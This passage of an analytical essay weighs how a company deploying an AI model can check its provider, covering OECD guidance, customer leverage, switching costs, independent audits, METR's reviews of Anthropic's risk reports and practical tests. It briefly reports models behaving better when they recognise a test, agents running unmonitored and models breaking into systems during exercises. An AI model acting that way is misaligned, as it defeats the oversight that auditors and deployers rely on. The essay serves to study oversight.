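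However, a shared examination covers only what the customers have in common. The software firm adds its own instructions and filters, and it may retrain the model. Hopkins and colleagues compare ordinary components to Lego bricks, which keep their shape when joined, and AI components to a blended soup. Once a company has retrained a model, it is hard to separate the effects of the original model from those of the new data. In their fairness study, a downstream developer could undo a property that the upstream developer had deliberately built in, though it then did somewhat worse on its other aims. A clean report on the provider's model would therefore be good evidence for a firm that uses the model unchanged, but much weaker evidence for one that has retrained it.

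Sharing an examination also magnifies its mistakes. The false safety report on the Karachi factory misled only the buyers of its clothes. If an examiner overlooks a fault in a leading model, thousands of companies will rely on the same report and the fault will appear in all their products. Customers who share the cost could reasonably pay for two independent examinations.

### Models change faster than auditors return

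According to Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, a new best model arrives every few months. A company that always upgraded could therefore go through several models between yearly audits. It could instead stay on an older version, but only until the provider withdraws it.

Physical suppliers can change quickly too, as when an armed group captures an approved mine. Re-inspecting the mine means sending people down a dangerous road, whereas a customer can rerun an automated test on a new model within hours. Fast change is a bigger problem for examinations that depend on months of interviews and expert study, but some of these cover the provider's security and management, which probably change more slowly than its models.

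### What lies inside the company

The insurer can learn more from the model itself than a buyer can from a phone or a shirt, because much of what the insurer cares about is the model's behaviour, which it can test.

A model provider's conduct is as hard for customers to check as the origin of tin. A clothing brand worried about a factory's conduct could insist on an inspection, but few AI customers could get an inspector into a provider's offices. The closest parallel with factories is the treatment of data labellers, who may work for a contractor several tiers from the customer. They have the same reasons as garment workers to be careful about what they tell an auditor.

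A model may recognise a test and behave better during it without anybody at the provider intending this. Physical supply chains have no good equivalent. To mislead an auditor, factory managers have to coach workers and unlock doors before the visit. Model tests are a little like the interviews in Xinjiang, where observers heard only what it was safe to say, but they are much more informative because models do fail them. A clean result is still weaker evidence than an engineer's reinspection of a repaired column, because inspection doesn't affect the column.

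### The OECD's control points

The case for concentrating checks on model providers rests on the OECD's idea of control points. Its 2018 guidance also calls them "choke points" and gives four things to look for:

- a stage where companies transform the material and information about its origin may merge or disappear
- a small number of companies that handle most of the inputs
- the place where companies near the end of the chain have the most leverage
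- existing audit programmes that buyers can use

Smelters meet all four criteria fairly well. They can also see further up the supply chain than a phone maker can, so the phone maker checks whether the smelter is checking the mines that supply it.

According to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD approved its AI guidance in January 2026 and published it on 19 February. The guidance has a shorter list of characteristics for identifying control points. They are generally few but connected to many other companies, and they "are (or soon will be) the subject of regulations and audits". The OECD suggests that some large enterprises "may meet many" of these characteristics, and gives semiconductor manufacturers, foundation models and very large online platforms as examples. The general definition of a control point still includes leverage, but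 the list no longer includes being the place where buyers have the most leverage, a criterion on which model providers would do badly.

An insurer following this advice would use its contract to require the software firm to identify its model provider and the provider to meet certain due diligence expectations. It could also join a confidential information-sharing system or an industry scheme. Finding that a control point does its own due diligence "provides some comfort", in the OECD's words, that somebody has identified and dealt with the risks. The insurer would not then have to investigate every other company in the chain.

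How much a supplier's due diligence should reassure its customers depends on where the harm begins. A phone maker is concerned about a smelter mostly because of the mines that supply it, so it wants the smelter to check those mines well. The same reasoning applies to a model provider's labelling contractors, but much less to the model, which the provider makes itself. A provider could have excellent committees and procedures and still sell a model that encourages self-harm in one conversation out of 100,000.

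### Are model providers already regulated and audited?

The OECD adds that checking control points avoids duplication, because most of them already face audits, rules on public reporting or "some form of regulatory control". A footnote cites three EU laws:

- **The Digital Services Act** requires independent audits, but of very large online platforms and search engines. A company that only sells access to a model falls outside that duty.
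- **The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive** will not apply to anyone until July 2029.
- **The AI Act** does regulate foundation models, but it does not oblige their providers to hire an independent auditor.

The premise is true of regulation but mostly untrue of audits, at least under these laws. Some providers let outsiders examine their models, with mixed results. The OECD's sentence is defensible because it says "or", so a reporting requirement alone would satisfy it, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that somebody has already audited the model.

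The argument about duplication has another weakness. A phone maker can avoid repeating a smelter audit because the industry publishes a list of smelters that passed. But the insurer can't see the file the AI Office receives, so it would have to trust the regulator's findings without reading them.

Complying with AI laws would also leave parts of due diligence undone. The OECD acknowledges that other AI frameworks cover remedy and consultation with affected people less fully. OECD Watch's *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI* argues that the guidance should state these gaps explicitly, not just imply them. A provider could meet every documentation duty in the AI Act without giving injured people a way to complain.

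### How much leverage does a customer have?

The OECD lists several ways to put pressure on a supplier. A company can raise the problem with the supplier's staff, managers or board, write expectations into contracts, offer longer contracts or future orders in return for better conduct, take the matter to regulators, or warn that it may leave. Most of these depend on the supplier wanting to keep the customer.

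Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that rate, the company takes in the hypothetical software firm's annual bill of €300,000 in under three minutes. About 2,000 such firms would have to act together to make up 1% of its sales.

A model provider has far more power over a software firm that uses its model than the firm has over the provider, since the firm can only stop paying. The OECD points out that a company can still influence its customers after a sale by restricting services that the AI system needs, such as updates or servers. A provider can therefore switch off the firm's product.

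Customers are more powerful as a group. Many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to Anthropic's stock market prospectus (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The company has a strong reason to keep them happy, because it has committed to buying at least $475 billion of computing in the future and must pay for much of it whether or not customers stay.

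Buyers do seem to respond to quality. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter largely to a period when its models compared less well with competitors'. But Anthropic still grew 45% in those three months, and buyers were reacting to qualities they could observe, so the slowdown is not evidence that they would leave over poorly guarded weights.

Kahn also reports that Anthropic increasingly offers lower prices to business customers who sign multi-year contracts they cannot cancel. The OECD treats a long contract as a possible reward for good conduct, but a customer that signs one without safety conditions can no longer threaten to leave. Before signing, a customer should ask for failure rates and notice of new versions.

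Small customers could pool their efforts. The OECD recommends working through industry associations within the limits of competition law, which could make a joint refusal to buy risky. A more promising option, from the OECD's 2018 guidance, is for companies that discover they share a supplier to commission an assessment of it together. Twenty insurers would still be tiny customers, but together they could afford a much better assessment than one insurer could.

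### When leaving is difficult or impossible

A customer's threat to leave a supplier is credible only if the customer could carry it out. The OECD concedes that customers may find makers of general-purpose models or advanced chips "difficult or impossible to disengage from", because there are only "a small handful" of them, and that nobody yet fully understands what leaving these suppliers would involve.

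Some evidence on the difficulty comes from a survey by the news site VentureBeat in October 2026, which Marshall describes. It covered people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, and 47% of them reported that their company had replaced the model inside a working product in the past year. Of that group:

- 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, including 36% who needed more than a month
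- 13% found the change almost effortless
- 45% saw performance drop and had to rework the product, or went back to the old model

Retraining adds to the work of changing models, and PayPal decided to do less of it, partly because its engineers would have to repeat it for each new model. Companies may also overestimate how easily they can change supplier. In a survey of 500 American executives by Zapier, which sells automation software, 89% expected to be able to change AI supplier within a month, but only 42% of those who tried said it went smoothly, according to 商傳媒's *企業換AI供應商落差大 僅四成順利轉移引發綁架警訊* (2026).

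A few weeks of engineering is inconvenient but feasible. Many companies also have an alternative available. A chart in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) shows that the share running at least three families of models has risen from 68% to 81%, although a company can still depend on a single model for each product. "Impossible" therefore seems too strong for switching providers, but about right for an insurer that wants a leading model and objects to something all the leading providers do. For example, if none of them publishes how often its model encourages self-harm, the insurer could spend a month on engineering to switch and still not know the rate for its new model.

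The OECD treats leaving a supplier as a last resort. A company may leave if attempts to fix the problem have failed, if it considers a fix unfeasible, or if the harm is severe enough. It should weigh its leverage over the supplier, the severity of the harm, how much it needs the supplier, and whom its departure might hurt. Staying is often better when improvement is realistic.

If the insurer can't leave, the OECD advises it to report the situation internally, keep monitoring the provider and reconsider when circumstances change. The insurer might keep a file of known incidents and review its decision whenever its contract with the software firm comes up for renewal. The OECD adds that it may be in a company's interest to explain publicly why it is staying, what pressure it is applying and how it will monitor the provider.

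This advice is honest, and it would keep the insurer from forgetting the problem. But it can make the model safer only if the provider responds, and a company could follow all of it for years without learning anything new about the model. The public explanation is probably the most useful part. If hundreds of companies announced that they were staying with a provider despite the same missing evidence, regulators would at least know what to ask for.

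### Customers with real leverage

Cloud companies are the clearest exception to the rule that AI customers have little leverage over model providers. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's sales went through Amazon and Google, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). Both companies also supply Anthropic with computing power and have invested in it. If Amazon refused to offer any model without published failure rates, every customer on its platform would benefit. But Amazon and Google earn money when the models sell, so they may want a model to pass a safety check, just as a clothing brand with an urgent order wants its factory to pass an inspection. Google also sells its own models, so a competitor might reasonably object to Google setting safety conditions for it.

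A few direct customers have been nearly as important. Two unnamed companies each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that some investors guess they are the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, though nobody has confirmed it. Both tools also let users choose competitors' models. If the guess is right, some of the strongest buyers are integrators, and a deployer may achieve more by pressing its integrator than by writing to the provider. Large customers' influence may be shrinking as Anthropic grows, since no customer has accounted for more than 10% of its revenue in 2026.

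Governments are customers that can also make laws and test models. Britain's AI Security Institute has read the private written reasoning of leading models in its experiments, which an ordinary customer could hardly demand. But a government can also use its power to have safeguards removed, so its leverage helps other customers only when it wants what they want.

A deployer that can't influence a provider may be able to do without one by moving to an open-weight model. The insurer's software firm could run its own copy, which no provider could change or withdraw, and outside experts could inspect the weights. Answering questions about flood cover may not require the most capable model. But the firm would have to maintain and secure the system itself, and it might have nobody to ask how the model was made.

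## Can independent auditors check the providers instead?

A customer that can't inspect a model provider could rely on an auditor who inspects it on behalf of all its customers. The auditor would see the test results, incident records and security arrangements that the provider keeps from its customers, then publish a conclusion without revealing the confidential details. Investors have long relied on financial auditors in this way. In AI, outside evaluators recently gained much deeper access to one leading provider, but that provider chose them and can remove evidence from what they publish.

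### What the auditors would check

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check whether a provider's safety claims are true and whether its practices comply with the law, industry standards and its own policies. An audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. They want auditors to examine the whole company as well as its products, because a model can do damage inside the company even if it is never released.

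Thousands of customers could then share one assessment, and those without AI specialists, such as most insurers, would gain the most. An insurer sued by an injured claimant could also cite the audit as evidence that it chose its supplier with reasonable care. Careful providers would benefit too, because careless competitors could no longer make the same claims while spending less.

This is the reasoning behind the view that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model. But an audit of the model would not have caught the software firm's filter deleting a helpline number. Brundage and colleagues accept this limit and also want finished products checked in the settings where they are used.

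There is some evidence that outsiders find problems a developer has missed. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and found safety faults that the developers then fixed. Both are government bodies that don't depend on fees from developers, so their record supports outside testing more than it supports private auditors.

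The plan also leaves out some deployers. It covers companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best, and mainly those that keep their weights private. An insurer that uses an older or open-weight model to save money might be relying on a model nobody has audited.

### The four assurance levels

An "audit" could mean a few days spent reviewing a provider's documents or years of continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such audits. At each higher level, the auditor sees more, takes less on trust and charges more.

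It helps to follow one claim through all four. Suppose a provider states that its model encourages self-harm in fewer than one conversation in a million. (The example is not from the paper.)

A **Level 1** audit covers a particular system over a limited time. The auditor gets some non-public information but depends heavily on what the provider supplies. It might read the provider's results and repeat some of the tests, but it would have to trust that the provider had handed over all its results and that the model it tested was the one customers use. It could conclude that the model did about as well on those tests as the provider claimed. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for all leading models.

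At **Level 2**, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole organisation. It might read raw transcripts and customer complaints, and ask staff whether anyone had dropped an embarrassing test. It could conclude that the company's safety work as a whole was broadly as described, but it would still have to trust that the records were complete. Level 2 is the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced providers.

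**Level 3** would rely on fewer assumptions. The auditor might collect incident records directly from the provider's systems instead of asking for them, and would probably find most honest mistakes, even subtle ones. A company determined to deceive the auditor might still succeed, since only the paper's top level is meant to protect against that.

**Level 4** would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. For the self-harm claim, the auditor would have to be able to detect forged logs, a test copy that was safer than the commercial model, and bad results that the company had never mentioned.

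Brundage and colleagues judge that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. One obstacle is that cryptographic proofs of which model answered a question are still too slow for the largest models. An auditor would also need a reliable account of everything the provider's computers were doing, and enough experts to interpret it. The provider would have to risk exposing its most valuable secrets to outsiders. The paper suggests having AI summarise or analyse material too sensitive to hand over, although somebody would then have to check that AI. It asks governments, philanthropists and the providers to pay for research and trial audits.

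Even level 4 protects only against a dishonest company. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, an honest provider and an excellent auditor could both be wrong about it.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, the non-profit evaluator that has worked most closely with Anthropic, has reviewed several of the company's reports on catastrophic risk. Three METR staff members contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, which sets out a standard that others can now use to assess METR.

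In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument drew on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but it agreed because its own tests and other later evidence had shown that the model was not capable enough. A customer could not have worked this out alone. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the non-public material available to the reviewers included five redacted passages, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

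Anthropic published its next report, the *Risk Report* (2026), in August. The report argued that the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, was low for several separate reasons. Models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

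Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had read the internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

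Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review, which relied on that one document, as relatively lightweight. It ranks at the bottom of the assurance scale, if it belongs on the scale at all. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. Its comments led METR to clarify some wording and improve part of the methodology, but not to change any conclusion.

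An unused veto still weakens a review, because readers can see the reviews a company allowed but may never hear of one it stopped. In this case Anthropic let through some severe criticism, which is a good sign about Anthropic but doesn't make the veto a good rule for other companies.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR had much better access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 140 person-days of work, whereas social auditors often get a day or two in a clothing factory. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models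 about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on these grounds but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

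Anthropic's reason is believable, since evidence about what makes AI research faster comes close to showing competitors how to speed up their own. But not every subject needs such heavy redactions. Earlier in the year, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the danger of AI agents going rogue inside those companies. The redactions in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions that METR marked. An auditor should be able to publish how often a model encourages self-harm, because that is much less useful to competitors than a way to speed up research.

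The access also exposed a gap between what Anthropic knew and what it published. According to Brinsa, Anthropic publicly reported in August that the speed-up from AI was considerable but less than double. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may well have been true, but it would have reassured readers more than the private one.

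The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic could limit what METR examined by declining individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. The assessment went deeper than level 1 requires by using internal records and staff interviews, but it covered a single question, whereas a level 2 audit would look at risks across the company.

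### Employee-like access

On 15 October 2026, while that assessment was under way, Anthropic announced a more permanent arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as "employee-like access" for a METR team, intended to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. According to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), six METR staff can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team can, and they have company hardware and a place to work.

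METR will publish its results, and Anthropic has no veto over its risk analysis, which is an improvement on the terms of the October review. In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. Under these terms, a company can withhold some of the reasons for a bad verdict, but it can't suppress the verdict itself, as it could with a veto.

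This kind of access is most useful for finding what a company left out. In its August report, Anthropic admitted some embarrassing episodes, including one in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the report reassuring only if one assumes Anthropic omitted nothing worse. No customer could test that assumption, but six people with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team have a fair chance of doing so.

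### Is METR independent enough?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, first promised embedded evaluators in September 2026 and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered "No", a month before the access began. The essay makes four main objections:

- **Personal ties.** METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules for financial auditors.
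- **Staff.** METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, and few of them evaluate models. Anthropic employs thousands.
- **Money.** METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which are their main product. Gyges also traces a $10 million grant to METR back to Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, though the grant came through the RAND Corporation and Gyges cannot prove that the foundation meant it for METR.
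- **Authority.** A bank can't opt out of supervision, but Anthropic can send METR home whenever it likes.

The last objection seems the most serious. METR can only publish its findings, not impose penalties as a bank supervisor can, and an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for its best evidence has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Gyges is right that the comparison with banking makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. The objection about staff is weaker, since six people can investigate a narrow question thoroughly, even if they can't monitor a whole company. METR used the tokens it received for the November assessment mostly to analyse Anthropic's data, so they were more like a work tool than a fee.

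METR's record gives some reason to doubt that its ties have made it lenient. It has twice said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. But in all three reviews it also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, so it has not yet had to publish a verdict that might force the company to delay a product, which would be a much harder test of its independence.

Anthropic's October announcement answers part of the objection. It states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with Accenture, a large consulting firm, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Several evaluators are better than one because it is harder to keep them all friendly. But Anthropic still chooses each of them, and the criteria do not address friendships or give any evaluator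 the right to stay.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish their evidence and methods. Outside scientists can then judge whether the evaluators did a good job, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. The paper is not a reply to Gyges, but it addresses the same worry. Ajeya Cotra worked on METR's investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and she thinks the published report came close to this ideal, although it left out METR's prompts and code. Readers of a fully transparent report would still have to trust that METR was not lying, but not that it had made every difficult judgement correctly.

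This is a good answer when an evaluator can publish its evidence. Six weeks later, METR published an assessment without most of its best evidence, so readers again had to rely on METR's judgement. An evaluator's ties and funding matter most when readers have to rely on its judgement.

Cotra also doubts that companies' claims about losing control of AI are ready for auditors, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence than verify what companies already claim. Her approach overlaps with that of Brundage and colleagues, who also want auditors to choose their own measures. Her doubt applies much less to claims about ordinary harms. For example, an auditor could test the claim "Our model encourages self-harm in fewer than one conversation in a million" today, at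 some expense.

### The White House deadlines

Outside auditors will soon be more common. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the government published for these commitments on 3 December.

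| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor, and publish a timetable for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for the controls, and try to have independent board members review whether it is keeping its promises |

The technical controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment and keep them from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible priority after a year in which models broke into real companies' systems during exercises, but it has little to do with how a chatbot treats a distressed claimant.

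The list leaves most of what makes an audit useful undefined. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments also do not specify what an auditor may see, who may edit its report, or whether customers will read it. Auditors will check each company against its own internal minimum standards. The company must hire its auditor a month before those standards are due, so the auditor may start work with nothing to audit against.

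Anthropic describes its pledge under the Accord as a partnership with "auditors or evaluators", but an evaluator can measure a model's abilities without confirming any of the company's claims. So a company could probably meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a modest set of tests.

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. That may change, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government is considering giving the agreement legal force. The agreement also has few signatories, and a deployer whose model comes from Amazon, Microsoft or Mistral gets no promise of an audit from that company.

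### How the arrangements compare with Gujarat

Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported far more truthfully after researchers changed who chose them, who paid them, who checked their readings and what they earned for accuracy. Neither METR's arrangement with Anthropic nor the Accord reproduces all four changes.

| | Gujarat's new rules | METR at Anthropic | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | Chance | Anthropic | Each company |
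| Who pays? | A common fund | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies free tokens | Unspecified, but probably each company |
| Who re-checks the work? | Independent engineers | No routine re-check | Unspecified |
| Who rewards accuracy? | The fund, with a bonus | Nobody, apart from the gain in reputation | Unspecified |

METR has the best payment arrangement. Anthropic pays it no fee, so its income does not depend on pleasing a client. If the Accord's auditors charge the companies that hire them, as the word "hire" suggests, they will be in the same position as auditors under Gujarat's old rules, and a company that dislikes a report can hire a different auditor the next year.

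Randomly assigning auditors would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where the researchers could draw from a pool of licensed auditors. Few organisations can evaluate a leading model, and some of those have ties to a provider. Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A levy on providers, paid into a fund that assigns the work, would be the closest equivalent to Gujarat's scheme.

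Re-checking should be easier for models than for factories. A plant in Gujarat might have been burning different fuel by the time the engineers returned, but a provider can keep an exact copy of the model that the first auditor tested. A second auditor could then repeat a fifth of the tests under the same conditions and get nearly the same results. The November assessment would be harder to re-check because it relied on interviews and on evidence that, according to METR, often had several plausible interpretations. A second team might reasonably disagree with the first, and outsiders could not tell which was right without seeing the redacted evidence.

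Paying for accuracy has a similar problem, because somebody has to know the right answer. A larger test can check an auditor's estimate of a self-harm rate, but not an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose one auditor puts that chance at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. The first gives a year without a catastrophe a probability of 99% and the second 99.9%, so a fund that sees such a year learns almost nothing about which of them deserves the bonus.

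For such verdicts, a body that inspects the auditors may be the best substitute. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American accounting firms and can punish them for bad work. The new body would review how an auditor reached its conclusion and could withdraw the auditor's accreditation. It would need the power to see redacted evidence, because otherwise it could check the verdict no better than the public can.

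Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator with the power to punish plants. METR reports to the public, and the Accord's auditors may report only to the company. Neither arrangement obliges a provider to fix what an auditor finds, though customers or governments can still act on better information.

### What a deployer can conclude from a published summary

An insurer will rarely see more than a summary, even if auditing develops as its supporters hope. Brundage and colleagues propose that the provider's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, receive the full reports, while everyone else receives a shortened or redacted version.

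The value of a clean summary depends on how often auditors pass something that should fail. Under Gujarat's old rules, auditors passed about 85% of readings when only 56% were within the limits. At most, then, about 66% of passes were correct (56 divided by 85, assuming auditors passed every reading that was within the limits), which is not much better than the 56% of all readings that were within them. After the reforms, the same calculation gives about 92% (56 divided by 61). Nobody has comparable figures for AI auditors, so the insurer can't calculate how much confidence to place in a pass. It can only judge whether the terms of the audit resemble Gujarat's old rules or the new ones.

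The insurer can draw a fairly narrow conclusion from METR's reviews of the August report: well-informed outsiders, some of whom had seen much more than any customer, thought catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in July 2026. That is useful to a company about to depend on Anthropic for years, but it has no bearing on OpenAI's or Google's models.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed mainly because they judged the models not capable enough to do the worst things, so the insurer should not read their verdict as praise for the models' character or for Anthropic's safeguards. That reason weakens as models become more capable. METR's November review of models from 15 July appeared almost four months after that date, and by then a customer could easily have moved to a newer model. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically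 when those conditions change. Under that rule, the insurer would at least know when to stop relying on an audit.

The reviews also leave out most of what could go wrong with a claims assistant. Anthropic's August report covered catastrophic risks from misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. A model could pass on all three and still encourage 20 claimants a year to hurt themselves. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover self-harm, but the Accord's deadlines do not require it. An auditor could use its own test questions to measure how often a named version of the model encourages self-harm. That rate would be more useful to the insurer than another finding about catastrophic risk, and it would reveal far less about how the provider builds its models than the evidence Anthropic redacted in November.

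## What checks are still worth a deployer's effort?

The insurer might wait years for an outside auditor to measure how its claims assistant treats distressed claimants. In the meantime, it can check its own product, limit the damage that hidden faults can do, and write better contracts. Some of these measures work even if the model provider discloses nothing.

### How buyers vet AI suppliers now

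Many companies don't know which of their suppliers use AI. Ncontracts, which sells software for managing suppliers, surveyed 173 people in financial services between November 2025 and January 2026. According to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Risks Rank High In Ncontracts Survey*, 72% were only partially aware of which suppliers used AI, and no organisation felt extremely confident about managing it. Respondents ranked AI and cybersecurity as their joint top concerns about suppliers. Ncontracts benefits when buyers feel unprepared, and its sample may not be typical. But regulators watch suppliers more closely in finance than in most industries, so buyers elsewhere are probably no better informed.

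*Enterprise AI Due Diligence* summarises a September 2025 survey of 136 organisations by Ethisphere and others, in which only 15% had AI clauses in their supplier codes of conduct and 14% had audited at least half of their suppliers. The low audit rate is not alarming, because some suppliers, such as those selling stationery, don't need an audit. The lack of AI clauses is harder to excuse, because adding one takes almost no effort.

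*How to Govern Externally Provided AI*, by Patel, describes the usual approach as "paper-based", consisting of a questionnaire before purchase, standard contract clauses and an internal policy. Patel considers these necessary but warns that on their own they can make governance look strong without changing much. Suppliers also keep adding features after the purchase.

The insurer should therefore start by listing the suppliers that use AI and the model behind each product. It can't examine them all closely. The OECD suggests that companies developing or operating many AI systems screen each new one with a short questionnaire and investigate further only if the answers point to high risk. This would work for a buyer too. The questionnaire is enough for a tool that corrects spelling in internal memos, but the claims assistant needs further investigation.

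### Tests and limits

Whenever the assistant changes, claims handlers could run 500 typical conversations and 3,000 test conversations with distressed claimants through the finished product and mark the results. At two minutes each, this takes about 117 hours, or roughly €6,000 if staff time costs €50 an hour. The check would catch frequent mistakes about flood cover and reveal the filter that deletes helpline numbers. It could still miss rare failures, especially those with a trigger nobody thought to test.

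Limits on what the assistant may do can reduce the damage from faults that nobody has found. The insurer could let it answer questions and open claims, but not refuse a claim, close one or change a claimant's bank details. The software firm should enforce these limits through account permissions, because a model can fail to follow a written instruction. Setting the permissions might take a few days of engineering. They won't prevent harm caused by what the assistant says.

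To reduce that danger, the insurer could use a separate detector to pass distressed claimants to a person before the assistant replies. Suppose one conversation in 100 involves distress, and the detector catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the others. Staff would take over about 38,000 conversations a year. At 15 minutes each, that is full-time work for about six people and costs around €470,000. If the assistant encourages self-harm only in conversations with distressed claimants, the expected number of such cases would fall from 20 a year to two. This estimate assumes the detector catches the most dangerous conversations at least as often as other distressed ones. It might catch them less often if it runs on the same model as the assistant.

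This is by far the most expensive check, and whether it is worth the money depends partly on how sure the insurer is that the danger exists. But the handover works even if nobody has found the fault, so no affordable amount of testing would give the same protection.

### Fixed versions, incident notice and logs

Many providers sell dated versions of a model and promise not to alter them before withdrawing them. To keep its test results valid, the insurer could name the version in its contract and require 30 days' notice before the software firm changes the model, its instructions or its filters. Patel also recommends a formal review when a supplier adds significant AI features to a product the company has already approved.

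This would catch changes the supplier discloses. The insurer can catch large undisclosed ones by comparing the assistant's answers each month with saved ones, which costs very little. A fixed version also keeps its old faults. A customer that stayed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 would have missed the much better behaviour that UK AISI measured in Mythos 5.1. The main cost is another €6,000 round of tests at each change, so the insurer should probably accept safety fixes quickly and other updates less often.

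Requiring notice of incidents is the cheapest way to learn from other customers' experience. The EU's Code of Practice does not require a provider to warn its customers after a death, so the insurer needs a contract clause. The software firm could promise to report any serious harm involving the same model within two days of learning of it. The firm can pass on only what the provider tells it, and neither company can report an incident that nobody recognised. The insurer could also spend an hour a week searching news and public incident databases, which would cost about €2,500 a year.

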